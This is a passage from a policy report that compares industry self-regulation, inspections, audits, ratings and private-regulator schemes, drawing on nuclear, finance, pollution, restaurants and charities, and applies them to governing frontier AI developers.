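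Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, although serious accidents are so rare that a study of this size could miss a moderate improvement. An auditor who checks only whether a company has the right management system can pass it even if its emissions haven't fallen. It may also matter who chooses and pays the auditor.

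### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

Supporters of self-regulation have a better example in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it on the recommendation of a presidential panel after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Explaining why they had acted, one of its founders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation", according to a transcript published by the NRC. Companies that thought compliance was enough had stopped looking for dangers the rules didn't cover.

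INPO sets performance objectives for how nuclear plants are run and sends teams to inspect every American plant against them. The nuclear commentator Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, gives much of the credit to the inspectors, who were experienced plant operators and knew where to look. According to a description held by the NRC, INPO had only 27 members, and the industry had given it the authority to put pressure on any of them.

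Responsible Care also relied on companies to pressure one another, but nuclear operators have a stronger reason to do so. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, reactor owners share the bill if an accident's costs exceed the damaged plant's own insurance. Devanney argues that the industry realized only after Three Mile Island that its members were therefore insuring one another. He adds that INPO membership, though officially voluntary, is effectively required because a plant without it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

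The NRC poses another threat. King and Lenox reported that INPO had twice shown the agency its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They cited the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful but called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC has also continued its own inspections. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations instead, although the NRC had sometimes not issued a safety notice because INPO had already sent one.

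Nobody can say with confidence how much each part contributed to the improvement. The industry's trade association, NEI, credits the companies' safety culture, a strong independent regulator and INPO together in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). Researchers could compare Responsible Care's members with the many firms outside it, but INPO has no such comparison group because every operator belongs. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that this is typical of concentrated industries, where nearly all firms adopt a code at about the same time. A code that every frontier AI developer adopted would be just as hard to evaluate.

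Federal regulation and Price-Anderson both existed before 1979 and didn't prevent Three Mile Island, which suggests that peer inspection added something they lacked. But one accident is weak evidence, and INPO has always operated alongside both. The record therefore supports adding peer inspection to a regulator's work, but provides almost no evidence on whether it could replace the regulator. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, likewise wanted an offshore drilling version of INPO in addition to strong federal regulation.

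Nuclear companies also had less reason to hide things from one another than AI companies do. Rees observed that government regulation had reduced competition between them. An electricity company was unlikely to lose customers by telling another how it had fixed a faulty valve, whereas a frontier developer that explains how it made a model safer may reveal how the model works.

### What a visit from an inspector changes

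Government inspection is also hard to evaluate, because inspectors often go where somebody has just been hurt. Injuries usually fall after a sudden rise whether or not anyone inspects, so an inspection can seem to have worked when it did nothing. But from 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some of the workplaces it inspected in dangerous industries.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar ones that it had not. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent relative to the comparison group. Both estimates are rough, and the data are compatible with a reduction in injuries of anywhere from 2 to 16 per cent.

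Levine (2012) told Congress that the study's researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of employers' records, because inspectors often order firms to keep better records, which makes injuries seem to rise. The improvement in safety lasted at least five years.

Inspections didn't drive firms out of business. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms and 5.6 per cent of the others had closed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The best estimate of the effect on employment was a rise of 2.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.5 per cent to a rise of 5.8 per cent. The effect on sales is less certain, with an interval from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent.

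These firms' claims for injured workers averaged about $25,000 a year, so a 26 per cent reduction saved employers and their insurers about $6,500 annually. Employers had apparently been overlooking hazards that were costing them money. This is some of the best evidence for the blind-spot claim outside a laboratory, although the researchers didn't measure what firms spent on the repairs.

The study was less of an experiment than its title implies, because the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample and chose the comparison group themselves from uninspected firms. For that reason, a Department of Labor review rated the evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

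The same team later studied a federal programme that did use a lottery, covering 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces in the country. According to Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, the pre-planned analysis found only 3 per cent fewer serious injuries at the workplaces selected for inspection, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07), and no effect on business. About a fifth of the selected workplaces were never inspected, and about a quarter of the others were inspected later, which makes inspections look less effective than they are. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, or 9 per cent. It also calculates that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing its targets better.

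An inspector's visit therefore reduces injuries, probably by a few per cent to a tenth, at little visible cost to the firm. Both studies compare firms that were already subject to the same rules, so they measure the effect of a visit, not the effect of having rules. They also leave out any firm that became more careful because it feared a visit.

Voluntary schemes rarely face a comparable test. Levine gave the example of a federal programme that recognises employers with good safety records. Its members have far fewer injuries than average, but a below-average injury rate is a condition of joining. Suppose 100 firms with average records adopt the programme's methods, and the methods have no effect. Two years later, some of the firms will have fewer injuries by luck. Only those firms can join, so every member will appear to have improved. Anyone who judges a voluntary AI code by the conduct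 of its signatories risks the same mistake.

### Copying finance's regulator for AI

The 2026 plans modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, are meant to combine an industry's knowledge with a government's power to compel. The fullest version is in two articles by the lawyer Mark Thomas. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) argues for compulsory membership, and *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) works out the details.

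| Feature | FINRA | Thomas's design for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every brokerage firm, more than 3,000 in all | American developers with a model trained on at least 10^26 calculations, perhaps a dozen firms |
| Board | 12 public members and 10 from the industry | Independent members outnumber industry members by two or three |
| Funding | Industry fees, for a budget of $1.3 billion | A charge on companies that supply computing power |
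| Supervisor | The SEC | A new agency built around the government's existing AI testing centre |
| If the body neglects a problem | The SEC can add to its rules or delete them | The supervisor sets a deadline, then writes the rule itself |
| Penalties | Fines, repayment, suspension or a permanent ban | Extra tests, fines, suspension of a model or, in extreme cases, a ban |

Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them. The proposals differ on who should supervise. Fortune reported that the plan Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop would give this role to the SEC. Thomas objects that, although the SEC knows how to oversee such bodies, it can't judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. He relies on the board for independence, because the president can now dismiss the heads of federal agencies at will.

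There is little direct evidence that FINRA makes brokers behave better than a government agency would. Every brokerage has to join, so, as with INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members. Thomas reports that the SEC has repeatedly found that the model's advantages in expertise, flexibility and cost outweigh its weaknesses. But the SEC supervises the system, so it isn't a neutral judge.

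FINRA's history mostly shows why such a body needs a supervisor. The Cato Institute recounts that gaps in the industry's self-regulation led Congress to give the SEC more power over it in 1975. In 1994 a scandal broke over Nasdaq dealers who kept their profit margins wide by avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar. The SEC afterwards required more public members on the governing board. Later, Bernie Madoff ran an enormous fraud from a member firm, which the SEC also missed. Each failure led to a reform, which supporters count in the model's favour. But the reforms came after investors had lost their money, and an AI disaster might not leave time to learn from it.

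Thomas concedes that Congress could in principle give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding, faster procedures and salaries of around $1 million for engineers, but argues that in practice it never does. The law professor Kevin Frazier also argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the dangers of advanced AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The case for copying FINRA therefore rests largely on what Congress will pass and whom the government can hire, not on evidence that industry bodies produce better conduct.

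AI has fewer firms than broking, so an inspector could know a dozen developers far better than FINRA can know 3,000 brokers. But each developer would have much more political influence than a typical broker. Thomas doubts that the developers would use the rules to shut out newcomers, since compliance would cost little compared with the billions they spend on computing power. Even so, he wants the supervisor to decide which firms count as members, because existing members would have an incentive to choose criteria that suit themselves.

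Penalties are also harder to use when an industry has so few firms. If FINRA expels a broker, the customers move to another. The Cato Institute (2026) pointed out that an AI body that blocked a developer's model could wipe out billions of dollars and years of research. The Constitution also limits how far Congress can give such power to a private organisation. If the body hesitated to block models, it would have to rely on lighter penalties, and a fine that deters a small broker may be too small to deter Google.

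FINRA's methods are poorly suited to rare disasters. It oversees thousands of firms, so it can see which kinds of misconduct are growing, and it can order a dishonest broker to repay customers. Repayment would not remedy a catastrophe, and a regulator would learn little from years without one. If the annual chance of a catastrophe were 1 per cent without a regulator and 0.5 per cent with one, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent without the regulator and 95 per cent with it. An AI body would have to rely on tests before release, and would need some way to know that models that pass them are safe.

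INPO is a better model than FINRA for rare disasters, but the plans don't copy the shared liability that gave nuclear operators a financial stake in one another's safety. Thomas expects competition to partly replace that incentive, because each developer will want inspectors to examine its rivals closely. That seems likely for rules that burden a developer's rivals more than the developer itself. But if a rule would slow every developer down, they would all have an interest in leaving it weak.

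The main argument for the model is speed. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends it by arguing that AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them, while larger changes often take a few months. Thomas proposed a similar fast track for updating AI tests in his first article, but in his second he requires the supervisor to approve every new rule, because courts don't let private bodies make binding rules without government approval. The body could then change its rules only as fast as the supervisor approved them, and the supervisor would need its own technical staff to properly review what the industry proposed.

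The companies themselves have chosen a less demanding approach. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three developers planned to create their standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would have fewer members than Responsible Care and deal with a far greater danger, but it would lack the regulatory backing that INPO and FINRA both have.

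## Audits and public ratings as a way to compare competitors

Outside certification had no measurable effect on emissions from Responsible Care plants. Companies in such schemes usually choose and pay their own auditors. A team of economists ran a trial in Gujarat, India, to find out how much that matters.

### Auditors who answer to the factory

Gujarat's factories already had to meet legal limits on each pollutant, the kind of common standard that Nešić asked for. Since 1996, many of the most polluting factories have also had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution board. The rules looked strict on paper, because the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

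In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although taking and analysing all the samples would typically have cost around 40,000. The researchers sent engineers from technical colleges to repeat the measurements at the same factories and see what the auditors had left out.

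Auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that only 41 per cent did. More than half of the factories that passed should therefore have failed. Auditors also put 73 per cent of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19 per cent there. Readers of the audits could not have told the clean factories from the dirty ones, even though the same limit applied to all of them.

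Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of the trial's 473 factories to a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

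Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5 per cent under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories that weren't paying them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the factories under the new system, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the board kept its harshest penalties for extreme readings. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. Honest audits reduced pollution in a state where a regulator was prepared to act on them, and the trial can't show what effect they would have without one.

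The experiment also can't show which of the changes mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. They suspect that each would have been weak alone. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody rechecks the readings, and rechecking achieves less if factories can reward lenient auditors with more business. The extra fee was about 21,000 rupees (roughly $420) per audit, which is cheap for an improvement of this size.

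### Grades in restaurant windows

Audit results in Gujarat went to a regulator, whereas public ratings go to customers, who may leave a bad performer. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their latest hygiene inspection result as a letter grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. The study made the grades the standard example of a rating that protects the public.

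Later research overturned the last of these findings. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles introduced the cards, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect".

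Jin and Leslie's other findings may still be right, but a higher inspection score doesn't prove that a kitchen is cleaner, because inspectors may become more lenient once a restaurant's income depends on the grade. *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections, found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. It also found that in New York a good score did little to predict how clean a restaurant would be at a later inspection, and that grading had shifted inspectors' time from the most hazardous restaurants to disputes over grades.

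Diners also have a selfish reason to read the card, because they could fall ill themselves. Like certification, a rating helps outsiders less, such as neighbours who put up with a restaurant's rubbish or noise, unless customers are as altruistic as Plant believes donors are.

### The price of a low overhead

For years, American charity raters relied heavily on overhead, the share of a charity's spending that goes on administration and fundraising. Anyone can calculate it from a tax return, and the calculation is the same for a food bank and a cancer charity. But overhead doesn't measure a charity's results, which donors want to know about.

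Suppose two charities each have $1 million to spend on mosquito nets. The first spends 5 per cent on overhead and doesn't check its deliveries, so a quarter of the nets go missing. The second spends 15 per cent on overhead, including staff who follow the deliveries, and loses 2 per cent of its nets. A donor who compares them by overhead will choose the first, although it gets $712,500 worth of nets to families and the second gets $833,000 worth to them.

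Many charities responded to the pressure by reporting less overhead than they had. *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) describes a study of more than 220,000 tax returns in which over a third of charities reported no fundraising costs and one in eight reported no management costs. Other charities did cut their overhead, and went without working computers or trained staff. Donors then came to see these low figures as normal and expected them from everyone else.

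Donors respond to overhead costs. *Avoiding Overhead Aversion in Charity* (Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy, 2014) describes an experiment in which 40,000 people received appeals for donations. About 3 per cent gave after an ordinary appeal, compared with about 9 per cent of those told that another donor had already paid the overhead. Fewer than 5 per cent gave when told that the other donor's money would match new gifts instead.

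In 2013 the heads of three organisations that inform American donors, including the rating site Charity Navigator, published an open letter saying that overhead was a poor measure of performance. Evaluators such as GiveWell instead estimate how much good a donation does. That takes far more work, so they can cover only a few charities.

A minimum standard is supposed to remove the advantage a charity gains by skipping checks. Overhead ratings increased that advantage because spending on checks counted as waste.

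### Scoring AI companies on openness

Two scorecards regularly compare AI developers. For one of them, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies since 2023 on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. The indicators cover how a company trains a model, how it controls the risks and how people use the model. The latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies.

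FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 and that leading developers increasingly withhold the sizes of their models and training datasets. Aigazine reports scores ranging from 95 for IBM to 14 for Midjourney, an image-generation company, with Mistral at 18.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the result as a loss of openness. That is probably right, but the two averages don't measure the same thing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) introduced new indicators, made several old ones harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time.

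The newcomers can't easily explain the whole fall. Even if all four had scored 14, the lowest score of any company, the other nine would have averaged about 52, which is still below 58. The stricter indicators might account for the rest. Raising a standard is often the right thing to do, but doing it repeatedly makes it harder to see whether companies are getting better or worse.

The index also measures disclosure, not safety. A developer could earn points for publishing an alarming test result and still release the model. IBM's score of 95 means that outsiders have more information about the company, but they must assess its safety themselves.

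### Grading AI companies on safety

For the second scorecard, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks independent experts to grade the leading developers. The latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies. Seven reviewers read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing, and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. Each company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

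| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D− | F |
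| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The index separates the companies into clear groups. A customer could learn from it that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do far more to test their models than DeepSeek or Mistral. It is worse at ranking companies within a group. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C, although OpenAI's score is 0.27 higher and 0.02 short of a C+. OpenAI's grade appears as a C+ in one place in the report's text. All three leaders have the same grade for risk assessment.

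Companies earn credit on some indicators for things that are not safety practices, such as filling in the institute's own survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. A company could take safety seriously and still reject that policy. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators within an area. Because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

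A more serious weakness is that the Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It works mainly from public documents, so when a company publishes nothing, reviewers can't tell whether its practices are poor or just undisclosed. Five of the nine companies answered the survey.

Publicity has led companies to disclose some information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. But there is little sign that grades have made companies safer. The best grade in the first edition was a C, according to *AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum, and the best grade is now a C+. Over a similar period, the four highest-ranked companies weakened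 their pledges to pause dangerous work, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Nobody can say what they would have done without the index, since it covers every major developer.

### Tests that outsiders can't compare

Much of the difficulty in comparing companies comes from their own safety tests. The result of a test for dangerous capabilities depends on how hard the testers try, whereas a pollution reading depends little on who takes it. One developer may give specialists several weeks with a version of the model that never refuses a request, while another gives them an afternoon with the public version. Both can truthfully report that the testers found nothing alarming, but only the first report is good evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

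Developers also choose which dangers to test for. The institute's reviewers complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain their choice. xAI published no data on whether its models can do AI research, though the leading developers test for this. None of the nine developers had run trials on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people cause serious harm.

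Even when two companies test for the same danger, they rarely state the numerical result that would make them act. A common minimum standard would need such a number and an agreed way to run the test. Without both, a company that tests thoroughly and publishes a worrying result may look worse than one that barely tests.

Outside testing would help if the testers were independent, but the reviewers found that almost no company had arranged a truly independent review. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid their outside testers, which is uncomfortably close to the old arrangement in Gujarat. Only OpenAI disclosed how external tests related to its own use of a model, and it said that outsiders finished testing after staff were already using the model widely. The auditors that developers are to hire under the White House accord will face the same problems.

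### A yardstick for limiting progress

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a much simpler common measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki wanted the measure to inform shared safety standards. Companies could agree on a limit and promise not to pass it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

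A language model gives a probability to every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that might come next. If the tokens that actually follow had the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_*N*, the model's loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*)/*N*,

and its perplexity is e^*L*. A lower value means better predictions. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. That is a perplexity of 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when their loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

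The proposal is attractive because it replaces a panel's opinion with a number, and because many of a model's abilities grow out of its skill at prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quoted a commentator, Tenobrus, who thought it much better than measuring computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. Publishing the figures also put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since rivals can now see how far it has come.

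Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to work together. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards a different kind of training. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers, which teaches it to solve problems and write software.

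Two of OpenAI's models show how much this second stage can add. According to The Rupture Brief, GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on perplexity would apply equally to both. Kaplan warned that companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

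Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this gap. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it is, and such a limit would give companies more reason to improve the later stages.

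The companies' figures can't be compared because each company measures its models on its own private code. A company's choice of test could decide whether it has broken the limit. Suppose the limit forbids a loss below 0.76, and a model has a loss of 0.5 on routine code and 1.0 on unusual code. If half of the test is routine code, the model scores 0.75 and breaks the limit, but if only 40 per cent is routine, it scores 0.80 and the company can carry on.

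A company that wants to keep going under this limit would also have a reason to make its model look bad at prediction, whereas restaurants and charities want their ratings to look good. It could choose difficult text, or leave some useful material out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. An outside body could prevent the first by testing every model on the same secret text, scored per character because companies divide text into tokens differently. It could not prevent the second without watching how companies train their models. Kaplan's reply did suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

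Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Gan's common rule depends on a limit of this kind. Companies could try to evade the limit by describing capability research as safety work or product development, so Westover and Sheffield prefer to count too much work as capability research rather than too little, even if this restricts some harmless work. They note that counting everything an AI company does would be the hardest definition to evade, but would leave no room for safety research.

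### Private regulators for AI

A government that can't keep up with testing methods could license private organisations to do the testing. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed that governments set the results they want, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that show they can achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Hadfield and Clark, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, thought governments were unlikely to invent better and cheaper tests themselves, and hoped that competition would lead the private regulators to do so.

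Hadfield and Clark's plan separates two tasks that industry self-regulation combines. Elected governments would make the political decision about how much risk to accept in return for faster progress, and private regulators would handle the technical question of how to detect that risk.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which developers that meet a private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers do with their models. These bodies would examine whole companies instead of single models, because developers update their models almost every week and any definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date. Several bodies would compete, and Ball takes no position on whose methods are best.

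Both versions make AI companies harder to compare. If two developers hire different regulators with different tests, a customer has to judge the regulators before they can interpret the certificates. Governments could reduce the problem by requiring every regulator to report some results in the same form, but that would also limit the experiments that are supposed to justify the market.

Legislators have begun to take up the idea. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI also publishes, describes the bills of 2026:

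- **United States:** the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers.
- **Connecticut:** a law passed in spring lets the state approve up to five verifiers for a pilot scheme. Their certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely.
- **California:** a bill offering certified developers a shield from lawsuits failed.
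- **Virginia:** a state commission is to study the model.

AI Frontiers objects that developers in these schemes would usually choose and pay their own certifiers. A verifier known to be strict could lose customers, as an honest auditor could in Gujarat. Government licensing offers some protection, but Gujarat licensed its auditors too. Duflo and colleagues' results suggest that verifiers would be more honest if someone other than the developer assigned them, paid them from a common fund and rechecked their work. But random assignment would remove much of the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark rely on.

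The essay's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. Developers would still choose their insurer, but an insurer that underestimated a risk would lose money, whereas a lenient auditor keeps the fee. Insurers also have a reason to inspect their customers and charge careful ones less. Shared liability had a similar effect on the American nuclear operators in INPO.

Insurance works less well for the largest disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than its assets. Suppose a policy pays out at most $1 billion. A careless developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion, and a careful one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Being careful prevents $90 million a year in expected harm to the public but cuts the insurer's expected payout by only $900,000, so the developer's premium would fall by only about 1 per cent of the harm prevented. Insurers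 also ignore any harm for which nobody can successfully sue.

### Paying regulators to stay vigilant

A government could also pay the private regulators itself. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of doing so. A bounty pays a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A vigilant payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company.

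In the model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. Investing costs 1 unit and lets the regulator catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while a regulator that doesn't invest catches none. AI companies see whether their regulator has invested before deciding how careful to be. Each regulator oversees two competing companies, and the government offers 1.2 units.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, no investment | Vigilant payment, good tests | Vigilant payment, no investment |
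|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator has good tests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In this example, a regulator paid through bounties always does better by not investing, although bounties look efficient because the government pays only for results. The central problem, shown in the bottom row, is that a regulator with good tests deters companies from unsafe work, so it has no violations to catch and no income. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies return to unsafe work. Public ratings of regulators could have the same flaw if they favoured those that exposed the most violations.

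With the vigilant payment, the regulator in the bottom row earns 0.2 units if it invests and nothing if it doesn't. More generally, let *k* be the cost of investing and *q* the chance that a regulator without good tests catches an unsafe company anyway. Investing pays when the government's payment *g* satisfies

*g* > *k*/(1 − *q*²).

With *k* = 1, the payment has to exceed 1 if such regulators catch no unsafe companies, and 1.33 if they catch half of them. The *q*² appears because a regulator with two unsafe companies keeps its money only if it catches both.

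The scheme is not perfectly stable, because if companies become safe out of habit, a regulator can stop investing and still collect the full 1.2 units until a company notices and starts taking risks again. Bova and colleagues found that a government regulator with equally good tests would deter more unsafe work, because it would never stop investing. But it would also punish risk-taking when the danger is low and speed is valuable. Private regulators tend not to invest in such cases, because companies would take the risk anyway and the regulators would probably lose their payment.

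That comparison favours private regulators only when the harm to outsiders is modest. When Bova and colleagues added harm to society equal to about a fifth of the benefit of getting AI early, excessive regulation mattered much less, and larger payments and stricter detection became worthwhile.

Vigilant payments also depend on the government finding out what a private regulator missed. In Gujarat, engineers checked the auditors' work by repeating a fifth of their measurements. A government would need to be able to repeat at least some of a private regulator's tests on AI models to know when to take its money back.

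## What AI companies did with their voluntary safety promises

AI companies made three sets of safety promises to governments, in 2023, 2024 and 2026, with no penalties for breaking them. Most of the leading developers have also written their own safety policies and revised them as competition grew. Nearly every leading developer signed at least one set, so researchers can't compare the signatories with similar companies that promised nothing.

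### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test powerful models before releasing them, guard them against theft and report publicly on their limits. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

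Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They used the wording of the commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

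The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13. Averages for the eight promises varied just as widely.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
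| Study risks to society and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share safety information with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Have testers try to make models misbehave | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The top figure is inflated because companies whose models don't produce sound or images received those points automatically. The eight companies whose models produce sound or images averaged 84 per cent.

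A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting weights as 17 per cent in their summary but 23 per cent in their results, and either figure is the lowest for any promise. The figures differ because the data-analysis firm Palantir has full marks in the detailed scores but is listed in the summary among the companies with none.

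This low score probably reflects secrecy more than neglect. Companies have a selfish reason to keep this promise, because a stolen model would hurt the company that paid to train it. Chemical firms had a similar reason to prevent accidents. But a company that described its defences in detail would help thieves, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Meta, which scored zero, had already published the weights of its main model. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators for weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

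The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting images of abuse. The average score of 53 per cent could therefore overstate or understate how well the companies behaved. The companies judged themselves even more generously. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding outsiders who find flaws, but didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

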